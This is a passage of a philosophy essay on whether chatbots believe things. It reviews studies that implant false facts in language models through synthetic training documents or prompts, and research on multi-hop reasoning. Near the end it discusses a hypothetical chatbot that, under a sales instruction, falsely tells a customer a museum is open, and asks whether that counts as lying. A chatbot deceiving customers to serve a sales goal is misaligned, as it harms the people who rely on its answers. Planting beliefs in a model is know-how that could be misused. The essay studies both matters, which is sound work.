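Models are trained on so much text about Paris that a correct answer about it may come largely from repetition. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a model on a false claim. Ordinary text contains few of the consequences of a false claim, so if the model applies the claim to new problems, it has probably inferred those consequences.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B on 24 false claims, including that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. For each claim, another model wrote documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that took the claim for granted. The researchers trained Llama on 40,000 of these documents, mixed with as many ordinary web pages.

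Some tests checked whether the model used the claim when nobody had mentioned it. For the claim about cakes, the tasks were to write software for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial kitchen, and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment, which depends on how hot the ovens run. The trained models generally used the implanted claim in tasks like these. They also tended to keep asserting it when told that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles, and when a second model argued against them for four turns. In a separate experiment with another model, Qwen3-32B, longer reasoning made almost no difference. Its reasoning mentioned that 350°F was the common advice, but it still answered 450°F.

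Slocum and colleagues compared this training with putting the claim in the prompt as persuasively as they could. The prompted model also used the claim in related tasks, but often abandoned it when challenged. Testing only whether the models used the claim would therefore have made the two methods look about equally good.

Training worked less well for claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but correctly called it false when asked to find the errors in a text that stated it. This looks very like the in-between cases among people, such as Ellen, who states her rule about Spanish nouns but breaks it in conversation. Unlike Ellen, though, the model was right in its explicit judgment and wrong in its calculations.

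Slocum and colleagues also examined the models' internal activity. Ordinary probes classified most of the implanted false claims as true, but probes trained specifically to find such claims detected all but the most plausible. The researchers suggest that a model might act as if something were true without really believing it, though they add that a detectable difference needn't mean disbelief. For a dispositionalist, the difference would matter only if it made the model act differently in some untested situation.

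*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that a model with an implanted belief may still be playing a role, or may hold the belief only in some contexts. Checking for an implanted belief is about as hard as checking for any other. Slocum and colleagues tested only isolated factual claims, mostly in a single model, and left open whether the results carry over to values or to large bodies of connected beliefs.

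Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to make a model believe facts from its prompt as deeply as facts it was trained on. They trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on documents about thousands of false facts, with each document's fact stated in a marked part of the prompt, and then put new false facts in the same place. Before this training, the model acted on the new fact without mentioning the prompt in 9 percent of its answers to simple questions. This rose to 65 percent after training on 100 facts and 86 percent after 10,000. The trained model also used the new facts in related reasoning, but under pressure it abandoned a fact more readily than a model trained on that fact alone.

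Sutradhar and Roger say that a model believes a fact when it behaves as if it believes it, which is close to belief*. But they rewarded some versions of the model for not revealing where the fact came from, and they warn that this makes the scores harder to trust. A model can learn to stop saying "according to the prompt" without otherwise treating the fact differently.

### Chains of inference

Claude could probably have stated each fact that the manganese question required, but it failed to combine them. It had to recall that manganese is element 25, add two, and recall that element 27 is cobalt. Researchers call each fact that a question requires a "hop". *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that models failed to combine two facts that researchers had added by training, unless they could write out the steps. They could succeed without doing so when one of the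 two facts was already familiar.

Later models do better. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) asked models questions such as "Which element's atomic number is the age at which Tesla died?" and made them answer immediately. Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. GPT-4 (2023) got 9.7 percent of the two-hop questions right, Claude Opus 4 got 31 percent, and Gemini 3 Pro got 60 percent. Gemini got 34 percent of the three-hop questions right, and every model was at or near chance on four-hop questions. *ImplicitHop* (2026) reports that accuracy also falls sharply in a set of open models as the chain gets longer, whether the facts come from training or from the prompt.

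One of Greenblatt's other tests is closer to the manganese question. When models had to add two numerical facts, Claude Opus 4.5 got 85.7 percent right and Gemini 3 Pro 89.0 percent. When they had to name the element whose atomic number was the sum, their scores fell to 7.3 and 36.0 percent. So models still often fail to name the element when they can't write anything down. But Claude could write out its steps in Schwitzgebel's trial, so these results don't show how a current model would do on his question, and they probably make it look harder than it is.

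Such failures may not count against belief*, because a model can also meet the condition about inference by entering a state that makes the conclusion easier to output later. A model that has written "Tesla died at 86" is in such a state, so a model that reaches radon in two written steps seems to meet the condition. People often need pencil and paper too, but we expect Joe to conclude that there is beer in the house without them. A model that had to write out inferences as simple as that would match the human stereotype less well.

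### Whose dispositions they are

The same result can count for or against a belief depending on whether the believer is the trained model, one conversation or the assistant character. Suppose a model says that Madrid is the capital of Spain, then drops the claim after eight turns of pressure. If the believer is the conversation, it started with the belief and lost it, like a person who loses an argument. If the believer is the trained model, nothing has changed, because a conversation doesn't alter the model's weights. It was disposed all along to say "Madrid" when first asked and to give in after enough pressure, and it will say "Madrid" again to the next user.

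Smolin and Wilder measured how much a model's answers depend on the reasoning that precedes them. They had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about a case five times, then started five continuations from each piece of reasoning and asked for a probability in each. The shared reasoning typically explained about half of the variation in the answers to a case. For example, the same model given the same profile might put the probability that a patient is ill at around 20 percent after one line of reasoning and around 40 percent after another. If only the trained model mattered, answers that shared a piece of reasoning would be no more alike than answers that didn't.

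A model's statements after one piece of reasoning still helped to predict its decisions after a different piece, though usually less well than its decisions after the same one. So the trained model has general tendencies, and more definite ones develop within each conversation. For a diagnosis, it seems better to ascribe the belief* to the conversation, because someone who wants to know what the chatbot will recommend next should look at what it has already written. For the capital of France, it hardly matters whether we ascribe the belief* to the model or to the conversation, since almost every conversation starts from the same answer.

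The same distinction separates the two ways of implanting a fact. When Slocum and colleagues train a model on false documents, they change what it is disposed to say in every conversation. When Sutradhar and Roger place a fact in the prompt, it affects only the conversations that contain it, so the same trained model could take opposite things for granted in two conversations at once. If the trained model were the believer, it would be a strange one, rather like Geraldine on a very large scale, but it is not strange for two separate conversations to disagree.

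None of these experiments isolates the assistant character. Researchers could vary the character while keeping the trained model and the questions the same, and see which answers and decisions change together. If they all changed with the character, that would be a reason to ascribe beliefs* to the character. If only the tone changed, and the model still planned routes around the real Paris, the character would explain little of the model's behavior.

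### A common fact and a matter of taste

Later research on preferences suggests that Schwitzgebel's result about waffles and eggs was only partly typical. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied choices with no right answer, such as what to name a child. Models tended to have strong preferences that they expressed repeatedly. But small changes in the question could switch some of these preferences on or off, and apparently unimportant changes could radically alter the overall pattern of choices.

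Results on moral and political questions are also mixed. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) compared the values that models expressed in ten long answers to the same question. The models were more consistent about everyday dilemmas than about broader topics such as crime and technology, and generally more consistent after the training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

If a language model states a preference whenever someone asks in the same words, but not when they rephrase the question, it doesn't fit the stereotype well. Someone who thinks waffles are better than eggs should say so however the question is worded, and should also tend to suggest waffles for brunch. But inconsistency needn't be a defect, because a person who likes both equally might also give a different answer each time, and we would say only that they have no opinion.

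The table rates the belief that Paris is the capital of France and the belief that waffles are better than eggs against each condition for belief*. The ratings for Paris apply to leading models in ordinary conversations. "Probably" means the evidence comes from informal trials or from tests of other facts.

| Condition for belief* | Paris is the capital of France | Waffles are better than eggs |
|---|---|---|
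| Says so when asked directly | Met | Not met in March 2025; untested in later models |
| Says so when it is relevant to something else | Probably met | Untested |
| Rarely denies it or claims not to know | Met without pressure; under sustained pressure, models have given up the equivalent fact about Madrid | Not met in March 2025; untested in later models |
| Draws the conclusions that follow from it | Probably met for short inferences; untested for long chains | Untested |
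| Keeps these dispositions unless new evidence appears | Partly met; how often pressure succeeds is untested | Not met in March 2025; untested in later models, whose other preferences often shift with wording |

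## Whether model belief is a matter of practical choice

Two people could accept every rating in that table and still disagree about whether ChatGPT believes that Paris is the capital of France. One might hold that only something that can feel can have beliefs, while the other might hold that a system believes a fact if it reliably states and uses that fact. Further tests of ChatGPT's answers wouldn't settle the dispute, because both people already agree about how it answers.

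Whether a model counts as believing something is partly a matter of choice. People can decide whether "belief" should require conscious experience, whether speech or action should count for more, and how close a match they need for a given purpose. But redefining the word doesn't change how the model is disposed to respond. A developer can change its responses through training, but that changes the model itself.

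Schwitzgebel also mentions evidence that crediting people with a virtue they only partly have can help them live up to it. Telling a chatbot that it believes something might likewise affect what it says for the rest of the conversation. But this would be a change in its dispositions, and we could test for it.

### What Daniel believes

Schwitzgebel's fullest argument for choosing between classifications on practical grounds is in *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief*. He starts from "antecedently open" cases, where more than one classification fits the facts well enough. A hypothetical conscious robot might or might not count as a person, depending on which features of persons we emphasize, while a coffee mug wouldn't count under any reasonable scheme. In open cases, he says, we should ask which classification best serves our interests and values.

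His main example for belief is Daniel, a graduate student who sincerely says that low-wage workers deserve as much respect as well-paid people. Daniel tips generously and defends the working poor in arguments with his right-leaning uncle. But when he tells a busser at a diner that clearing tables is as valuable as writing philosophy, it sounds false to both of them. He listens more respectfully to people who look successful. In a department store, he would think it rude for a poorly dressed customer to interrupt a well-dressed one, but he usually wouldn't mind if the well-dressed customer interrupted the poorly dressed one.

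Intellectualists hold that sincerely endorsing a claim is enough, or nearly enough, for believing it, so on their view Daniel believes what he says. Schwitzgebel thinks Daniel is in between believing it and not believing it. He had defended similar verdicts before on psychological grounds, but here he argues that philosophers should *choose* to use the word this way. He reasons that "belief" is one of the most important words in philosophy, so it should name the most important thing it plausibly could. He thinks how people act and react in general matters more than what they endorse on reflection, and he recommends the word "judgment" for the latter. To show how central "belief" is, he counted philosophy abstracts from 2000 to 2016 and found "belief", "believe" and related words in 13,480 of them, compared with 6,497 for "judgment" and its relatives.

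*Against Intellectualism about Belief* (Schwitzgebel 2021) gives three more specific reasons for its definition of belief: it better expresses what we value, keeps philosophers' attention on how people live, and discourages people from thinking too well of themselves. Under this definition, parents who say that their children's happiness matters more than their grades have to consider how they react to a bad report card before they credit themselves with believing it.

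Schwitzgebel acknowledges a drawback to the argument. If somebody asks Daniel whether he believes that the working poor deserve equal respect, they expect a plain yes, and "it's complicated" would give them the wrong idea. Philosophers could also keep "belief" for sincere endorsement and urge people to examine their behavior as well. Schwitzgebel doesn't object to this in principle, but he guesses that it would be slower to get philosophers to take behavior seriously. He may be right, but this is a guess about the habits of one profession. He also admits that his reasons won't persuade people with different values.

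The reason about self-flattery mostly doesn't apply to chatbots, since people who ask what a chatbot believes aren't assessing themselves. The reason about what we value does apply well. Someone who asks a chatbot to plan a trip cares whether it will both state a fact and use it. This is a practical argument for testing both abilities before saying that the chatbot believes* anything.

### Trina, Jordan and the missing asterisk

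Schwitzgebel also makes a practical argument, using the example of Trina, who "believes" that plaid dungarees are hideous, and Jordan, who only "schmelieves" it. He says they both "lululieve" it, which is his word for what they have in common. Of the three words, we could apply only "lululieve" with confidence to a new acquaintance, because we wouldn't know that person's inner structure. He concludes that lululieving is "what we meant, or should have meant, by 'believe' all along."

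The thought experiment shows that a word for the shared pattern would be useful. This is better evidence for a recommendation that we use "belief" to mean that pattern than for a claim that the word already meant it in English, because people don't always have the word that would be most useful to them.

Schwitzgebel also predicts that people will come to say that robots and chatbots believe things. They will need to tell each other how these systems are likely to respond, and "believes" is a convenient word for it. They will drop the asterisk in "believes*" because it is hard to pronounce. At first this will be a loose way of talking, but eventually it will become the word's literal meaning. By then, he says, asking whether robots "really believe" will probably seem "a philosopher's quibble".

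Instrumentalism is the view that talk of beliefs is only a tool for predicting behavior. Schwitzgebel says he is an instrumentalist about belief* but not about belief. As he uses the word "belief" today, an unfeeling robot would be at best an in-between believer, even if it were a perfect example of a believer*. He predicts that this usage will change.

The word "computer" shows how this could happen. In 1900, a computer was usually a person who did calculations for a living. Someone who said then that every computer needs to eat was right, and the later invention of computing machines didn't make that statement wrong. Similarly, if people in 2050 can correctly say "the robot believes the pills are in the drawer", this won't show that anyone who denies it today is mistaken.

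Schwitzgebel's position is consistent, but predicting the change doesn't show that it would be good. He argues in the same paper that experiences are too central to our interests in belief to leave out. If he is right, people would lose a word that covers both how someone acts and how things seem to them. He expects them to use other words to discuss whether robots are conscious. Those words would make up for the loss only if people noticed that "believes" no longer implied anything about consciousness.

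### Beliefs that exist but aren't real

Posłajko also thinks that we are free to change how we use "belief", and he has a lower opinion of the word as it stands. He calls his position minimal non-realism. As Bruno Mölder (2026) summarizes it, beliefs exist and people are often right when they ascribe them, but people who share a belief needn't be objectively alike in any way, and beliefs don't cause what people do.

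Posłajko holds that beliefs exist but aren't real. *Beliefs Are Real(ly for Social Animals)*, by Curry, explains that Posłajko uses "real" in a technical sense. A category is real if its members are objectively similar, figure in causal explanations and have some explanation in more basic facts. In *Defending Minimal Non-Realism*, Posłajko contrasts predators, which apparently have a lot in common besides hunting, with valves. There is nothing of substance to learn about valves in general beyond the definition. He compares beliefs to heads of state, which obviously exist and which diplomats need as a category. But some heads of state are figureheads and others are close to being dictators, and he sees little prospect of discovering anything surprising that is true of them all.

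To show how little believers have in common, Posłajko borrows an example from the philosopher Crispin Wright. Two people believe that the sea is cold. One stays on the beach, and the other, who enjoys cold water, goes in. Posłajko concludes that believing the sea is cold probably involves little more than saying that it is or nodding when others say so. Like the quiz-game version of dispositionalism, this leaves out reactions such as surprise at finding the water warm. But that surprise is already part of the stereotype, whereas Posłajko is asking for similarities that we would have to discover, and the example contains none.

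He considers the concept of belief "plastic" because it can be made precise in many ways, none of them objectively best. He also thinks the concept needs revising. He has no objection to people judging what others believe from their speech and behavior, but he thinks they are wrong to then infer that a stored inner state caused the behavior.

Most of Posłajko's commentators replied that ordinary people don't assume this. His main evidence is that people explain actions with "because", as in "She quit smoking because she believed it was affecting her health." Schwitzgebel answers that a glass can break because it was fragile, though fragility is only a disposition. In his reply to the commentators, Posłajko rejects a different comparison, with mathematical explanations such as "7 is prime because only 1 and 7 divide it", saying that actions aren't connected to reasons by necessity. He seems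 right, but this doesn't answer the glass example, since a fragile glass doesn't break by necessity either. He concedes that his claim about ordinary people was perhaps the riskiest part of his 2024 book, *Unreal Beliefs*.

Schwitzgebel thinks the ordinary idea of belief contains both deep and superficial elements, so philosophers can reasonably develop it in either direction. He also regards everyday categories like belief as "real enough". So far, the two philosophers differ mainly about the word "real" and about what ordinary people assume.

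They also differ about machines, which matters more in practice. Posłajko imagines a robot that is "basically a mix of a chatbot and a Roomba". It answers questions, sometimes argues for its answers, and steers itself toward goals somebody has set for it. He doubts that it is a true believer, because it has no motivations or plans of its own. He presents this as a stricter requirement than Schwitzgebel's, and it is stricter than the requirement for belief*. But Schwitzgebel wouldn't call the robot a full believer either if it had no experiences, so they could agree that it falls short of belief and disagree about what it lacks.

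Posłajko calls his proposal preliminary, and it seems too demanding for simple beliefs. Suppose an illness leaves a man with no initiative, so that he does only what his nurses ask. When he looks out of the window and sees rain, he still seems to believe that it is raining. Posłajko could reply that the illness has suppressed the man's motivations without removing them, whereas the robot never had any.

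Posłajko adds that we should ask whether we *should* call robots believers, as well as whether we can. Whether we should depends on whether doing so would help with our social and moral aims. Schwitzgebel could accept that, since he also thinks practical reasons should decide open cases.

### Changing the subject

If the meaning of "belief" changes, saying "yes, robots believe" in the new sense doesn't answer the question people are asking now. Mölder raises a version of this objection against Posłajko. If the present concept requires inner causes that don't exist, then at present nobody believes anything. Once we revise the concept, people have beliefs, although nothing in their minds has changed. Bantegnie, in *Dispositionalism and Realism*, also asks how Posłajko can say that there are beliefs now. Posłajko answers that people are mistaken only about what goes on inside believers, and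 are right about who believes what.

The answer is reasonable for human beings. Sailors who thought whales were fish could still point out a whale. But the answer doesn't help with chatbots, because people disagree about whether chatbots have beliefs at all.

Schwitzgebel can accept the objection, since he says openly that the meaning would change. The risk is that people will carry conclusions from one meaning to the other, as in this argument:

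1. Anything that fully believes something has conscious experiences.
2. Household robots fully believe things.
3. Therefore household robots have conscious experiences.

On Schwitzgebel's account, the first premise is true in the present sense of "believe", and the second might become true in the later sense. The conclusion doesn't follow, because no single sense makes both true. The reverse mistake could be just as harmful. A nurse who reasons that robots feel nothing, and therefore believe nothing, might not tell a robot that the pills are in a different drawer, and the robot would then go to the old one.

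### Who gets to choose

People who choose a definition may benefit from the answer it gives. A company advertising its chatbot's knowledge might prefer a definition on which the chatbot believes what it says, but prefer a stricter one when a customer accuses the chatbot of lying. Someone who has grown fond of a chatbot may very much want it to count as a believer. Schwitzgebel describes disputes over important terms as partly political battles "for control of our common disciplinary language".

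He can't say that interests should have no influence, because he argues that we should consult them. But his worry about Daniel suggests a safeguard. He distrusts intellectualism partly because it lets people credit themselves with admirable beliefs just for saying admirable things. We should be similarly suspicious of any definition that suits the person proposing it, and we can require that person to apply it to other cases. A company that says its chatbot can't lie because it has no experiences shouldn't also advertise what the chatbot "believes" without explaining that the word is being used in a different sense.

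The safeguard works only if everyone with a stake can object. If chatbots have interests, those interests should count when people decide how to talk about chatbots. But choosing a definition of belief doesn't reveal whether chatbots have interests, so people may have to choose one without knowing whose interests are at stake.

### Kelp and chatbots

All this assumes that the question is open, but scientists might discover that belief is a natural category, and then its boundaries wouldn't be ours to choose. Bantegnie, a dispositionalist, suggests two tests that could show beliefs to be real. Psychologists could check whether the dispositions that make up a belief go together in a law-like way, and neuroscientists could check whether the same underlying property produces them in all believers.

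Suppose neuroscientists found one mechanism behind every human belief and nothing like it in any chatbot. Schwitzgebel would say that they had learned how *humans* believe, not what belief is. Posłajko would be readier to change his mind, because he considers it an open empirical question whether beliefs are real. He says that realism would be the stronger view if researchers found a natural category that kept what philosophers care about in belief. So on his view, we are free to choose whether to attribute beliefs to models partly because researchers haven't found such a category.

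Such a discovery would certainly justify having a word for the category. Whether that word should be "belief" depends on how far people would let scientists correct their use of it. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) discusses a case where scientists did correct ordinary usage. Kelp looks like a plant, but biologists don't classify it as one. Ordinary usage still helped determine which natural category "plant" should name. The category of all green plants fits that usage better than narrower categories that would exclude many things people call plants.

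Grzankowski and colleagues apply the same reasoning to chatbots. Many people say that chatbots know, think and want things. They take this as evidence about what such words mean, though other considerations could outweigh it. Anyone who claims that no chatbot believes anything would have to explain why so many people are wrong. Sometimes there is a good explanation, as when users mistake a very simple chatbot like ELIZA for something with a mind.

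One common way to explain away attributions of belief to a model is to show that its success doesn't carry over to slightly different tasks. If a student passes only one tutor's arithmetic tests, the tutor may suspect that the student has memorized the answers. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that a failure can have other causes. Some models miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry" because they read text in chunks such as "str", "aw" and "berry" rather than letter by letter. This is more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning, so on Schwitzgebel's account we might excuse the failure.

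The researchers claim only that we may ascribe states that we can understand in an undemanding way. Their example is "F-belief", named after Fodor, an inner representation that has the right content and plays the causal role people expect of a belief. Like belief*, it doesn't require experience. But a system with the right pattern of responses and no such inner representation would have a belief* without an F-belief. So people who agree to use "belief" in an undemanding sense still have to say which undemanding sense they mean.

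The appeal to ordinary usage limits our choice less than it first appears to. When people say that a chatbot "believes" something, they may be applying the concept they have always had, or they may already be giving the word the new meaning that Schwitzgebel predicts. We can't tell which by counting how often they say it. It would help more to ask what else they expect of the chatbot, such as whether they think it would be surprised to learn that it was wrong. In a reply to a reader of his blog, Schwitzgebel says that he is willing to stretch ordinary language but not to do "violence" to it. That rules out deciding that a printed list of capitals believes its contents, but it doesn't settle whether we can decide that chatbots have beliefs.

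### A museum that closes on Tuesdays

In another reply, Schwitzgebel considers someone who is brave on the battlefield but cowardly everywhere else. He says that during a battle we should just call that person courageous, because that is the part of their character that matters there. His advice about belief* is similar: an ascription need only be good enough for the purposes at hand.

A ticket company uses the chatbot to answer customers and plan visits. When asked whether the city museum closes on Tuesdays, it correctly answers yes in 98 of 100 trials. The company then asks it to plan 100 two-day trips, each covering a Tuesday and Wednesday and including one visit to the museum. It puts the visit on Wednesday in 70 of them, compared with about 50 expected if it chose the day at random. If the chatbot picks a day at random whenever it isn't using the fact, it uses the fact in about 40 of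 the plans, since 40 plus half of the other 60 is 70. Like Daniel, it reliably states the fact but only sometimes acts on it.

A user who wants to check the museum's closing day needs only the first result. Saying "the chatbot believes the museum closes on Tuesdays" is harmless for that purpose, since the user will do the planning. The chatbot's answer must also be true, which no theory of belief can guarantee.

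An auditor has the harder task of determining whether the chatbot lied to a customer. The company had told the chatbot to sell as many Tuesday tickets as it could, and the chatbot assured the customer that the museum opens on Tuesdays. Lying is commonly defined as saying something one believes to be false, usually in order to deceive. So the auditor needs to know what the chatbot took to be true in that conversation, and why it made the claim.

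To find out, the auditor can run the conversation again many times, which nobody can do with a human suspect. Suppose the chatbot denies the closure in 40 of 100 runs with the sales instruction and in 2 of 100 without it. Then the instruction accounts for about 38 of the 40 denials. Most of them are therefore not ordinary slips, but the chatbot might have deceived itself into believing the museum was open. So, after each denial, the auditor asks the chatbot to send a staff member to collect leaflets from the museum on either Tuesday or Wednesday. If it still chooses Wednesday about 70 percent of the time, the instruction has probably changed what the chatbot tells customers without changing how it plans. If it now usually chooses Tuesday, the denial looks more like a mistake or self-deception.

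Suppose the chatbot still chooses Wednesday about 70 percent of the time. The auditor can't simply say that it believed the museum was closed, because it never used that fact reliably. If lying requires believing the opposite of what one says, and the chatbot is somewhere between believing and not believing, there may be no definite answer to whether it lied.

But a lie doesn't seem to require a clear-cut belief. Suppose Daniel, to keep the peace at dinner, tells his uncle that bussers deserve less respect than lawyers. Most people would call this a lie, even after learning how he behaves in diners, because he sincerely judges the opposite. So it seems better to define lying by what Schwitzgebel calls judgment than by belief. The chatbot's nearest equivalent to a judgment is what it says when nothing gives it a reason to say otherwise, which is almost always that the museum is closed. On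 this standard, the denial comes close to a lie. It fully counts as one only if the chatbot was trying to deceive the customer, and ascribing intentions to a chatbot raises many of the same difficulties as ascribing beliefs. The auditor can report that a sales instruction led the chatbot to contradict what it otherwise says, without settling whether to call this lying.

A third person wants to know what people owe the chatbot, for instance whether it would be wrong to delete it. This person needs to know whether the chatbot has experiences, and perhaps whether it has aims of its own that people could frustrate. Its record on museum closures hardly matters here, because a chatbot could suffer or feel nothing however well it planned trips. Nobody knows how to test reliably for experiences, so whether the chatbot has the belief in full remains unsettled.

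| Who is asking | What they most need to know | Whether the chatbot believes that the museum closes on Tuesdays |
|---|---|---|
| A user checking the fact | What it says when asked | Yes, for this purpose |
| An auditor investigating a denial | What it took to be true in that conversation, and why it said otherwise | In between, though its denial may still come close to a lie |
| Someone asking what people owe it | Whether it has experiences and aims of its own | Unsettled, and at best in between if it feels nothing |

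These answers don't conflict as long as each person makes clear what they are asking. But one person's answer doesn't settle another's question. The auditor can't conclude that the chatbot lied just because the user was right to say that it "believes" the museum is closed, and a company can't dismiss the auditor's findings by pointing out that its chatbot feels nothing.

All three also have to accept the same test results. If the user says that the chatbot believes the museum closes on Tuesdays, and therefore trusts it to plan a visit, the user is making a mistake however belief is defined. On a two-day trip like those in the trials, the chatbot has about a 30 percent chance of sending the user there on Tuesday.
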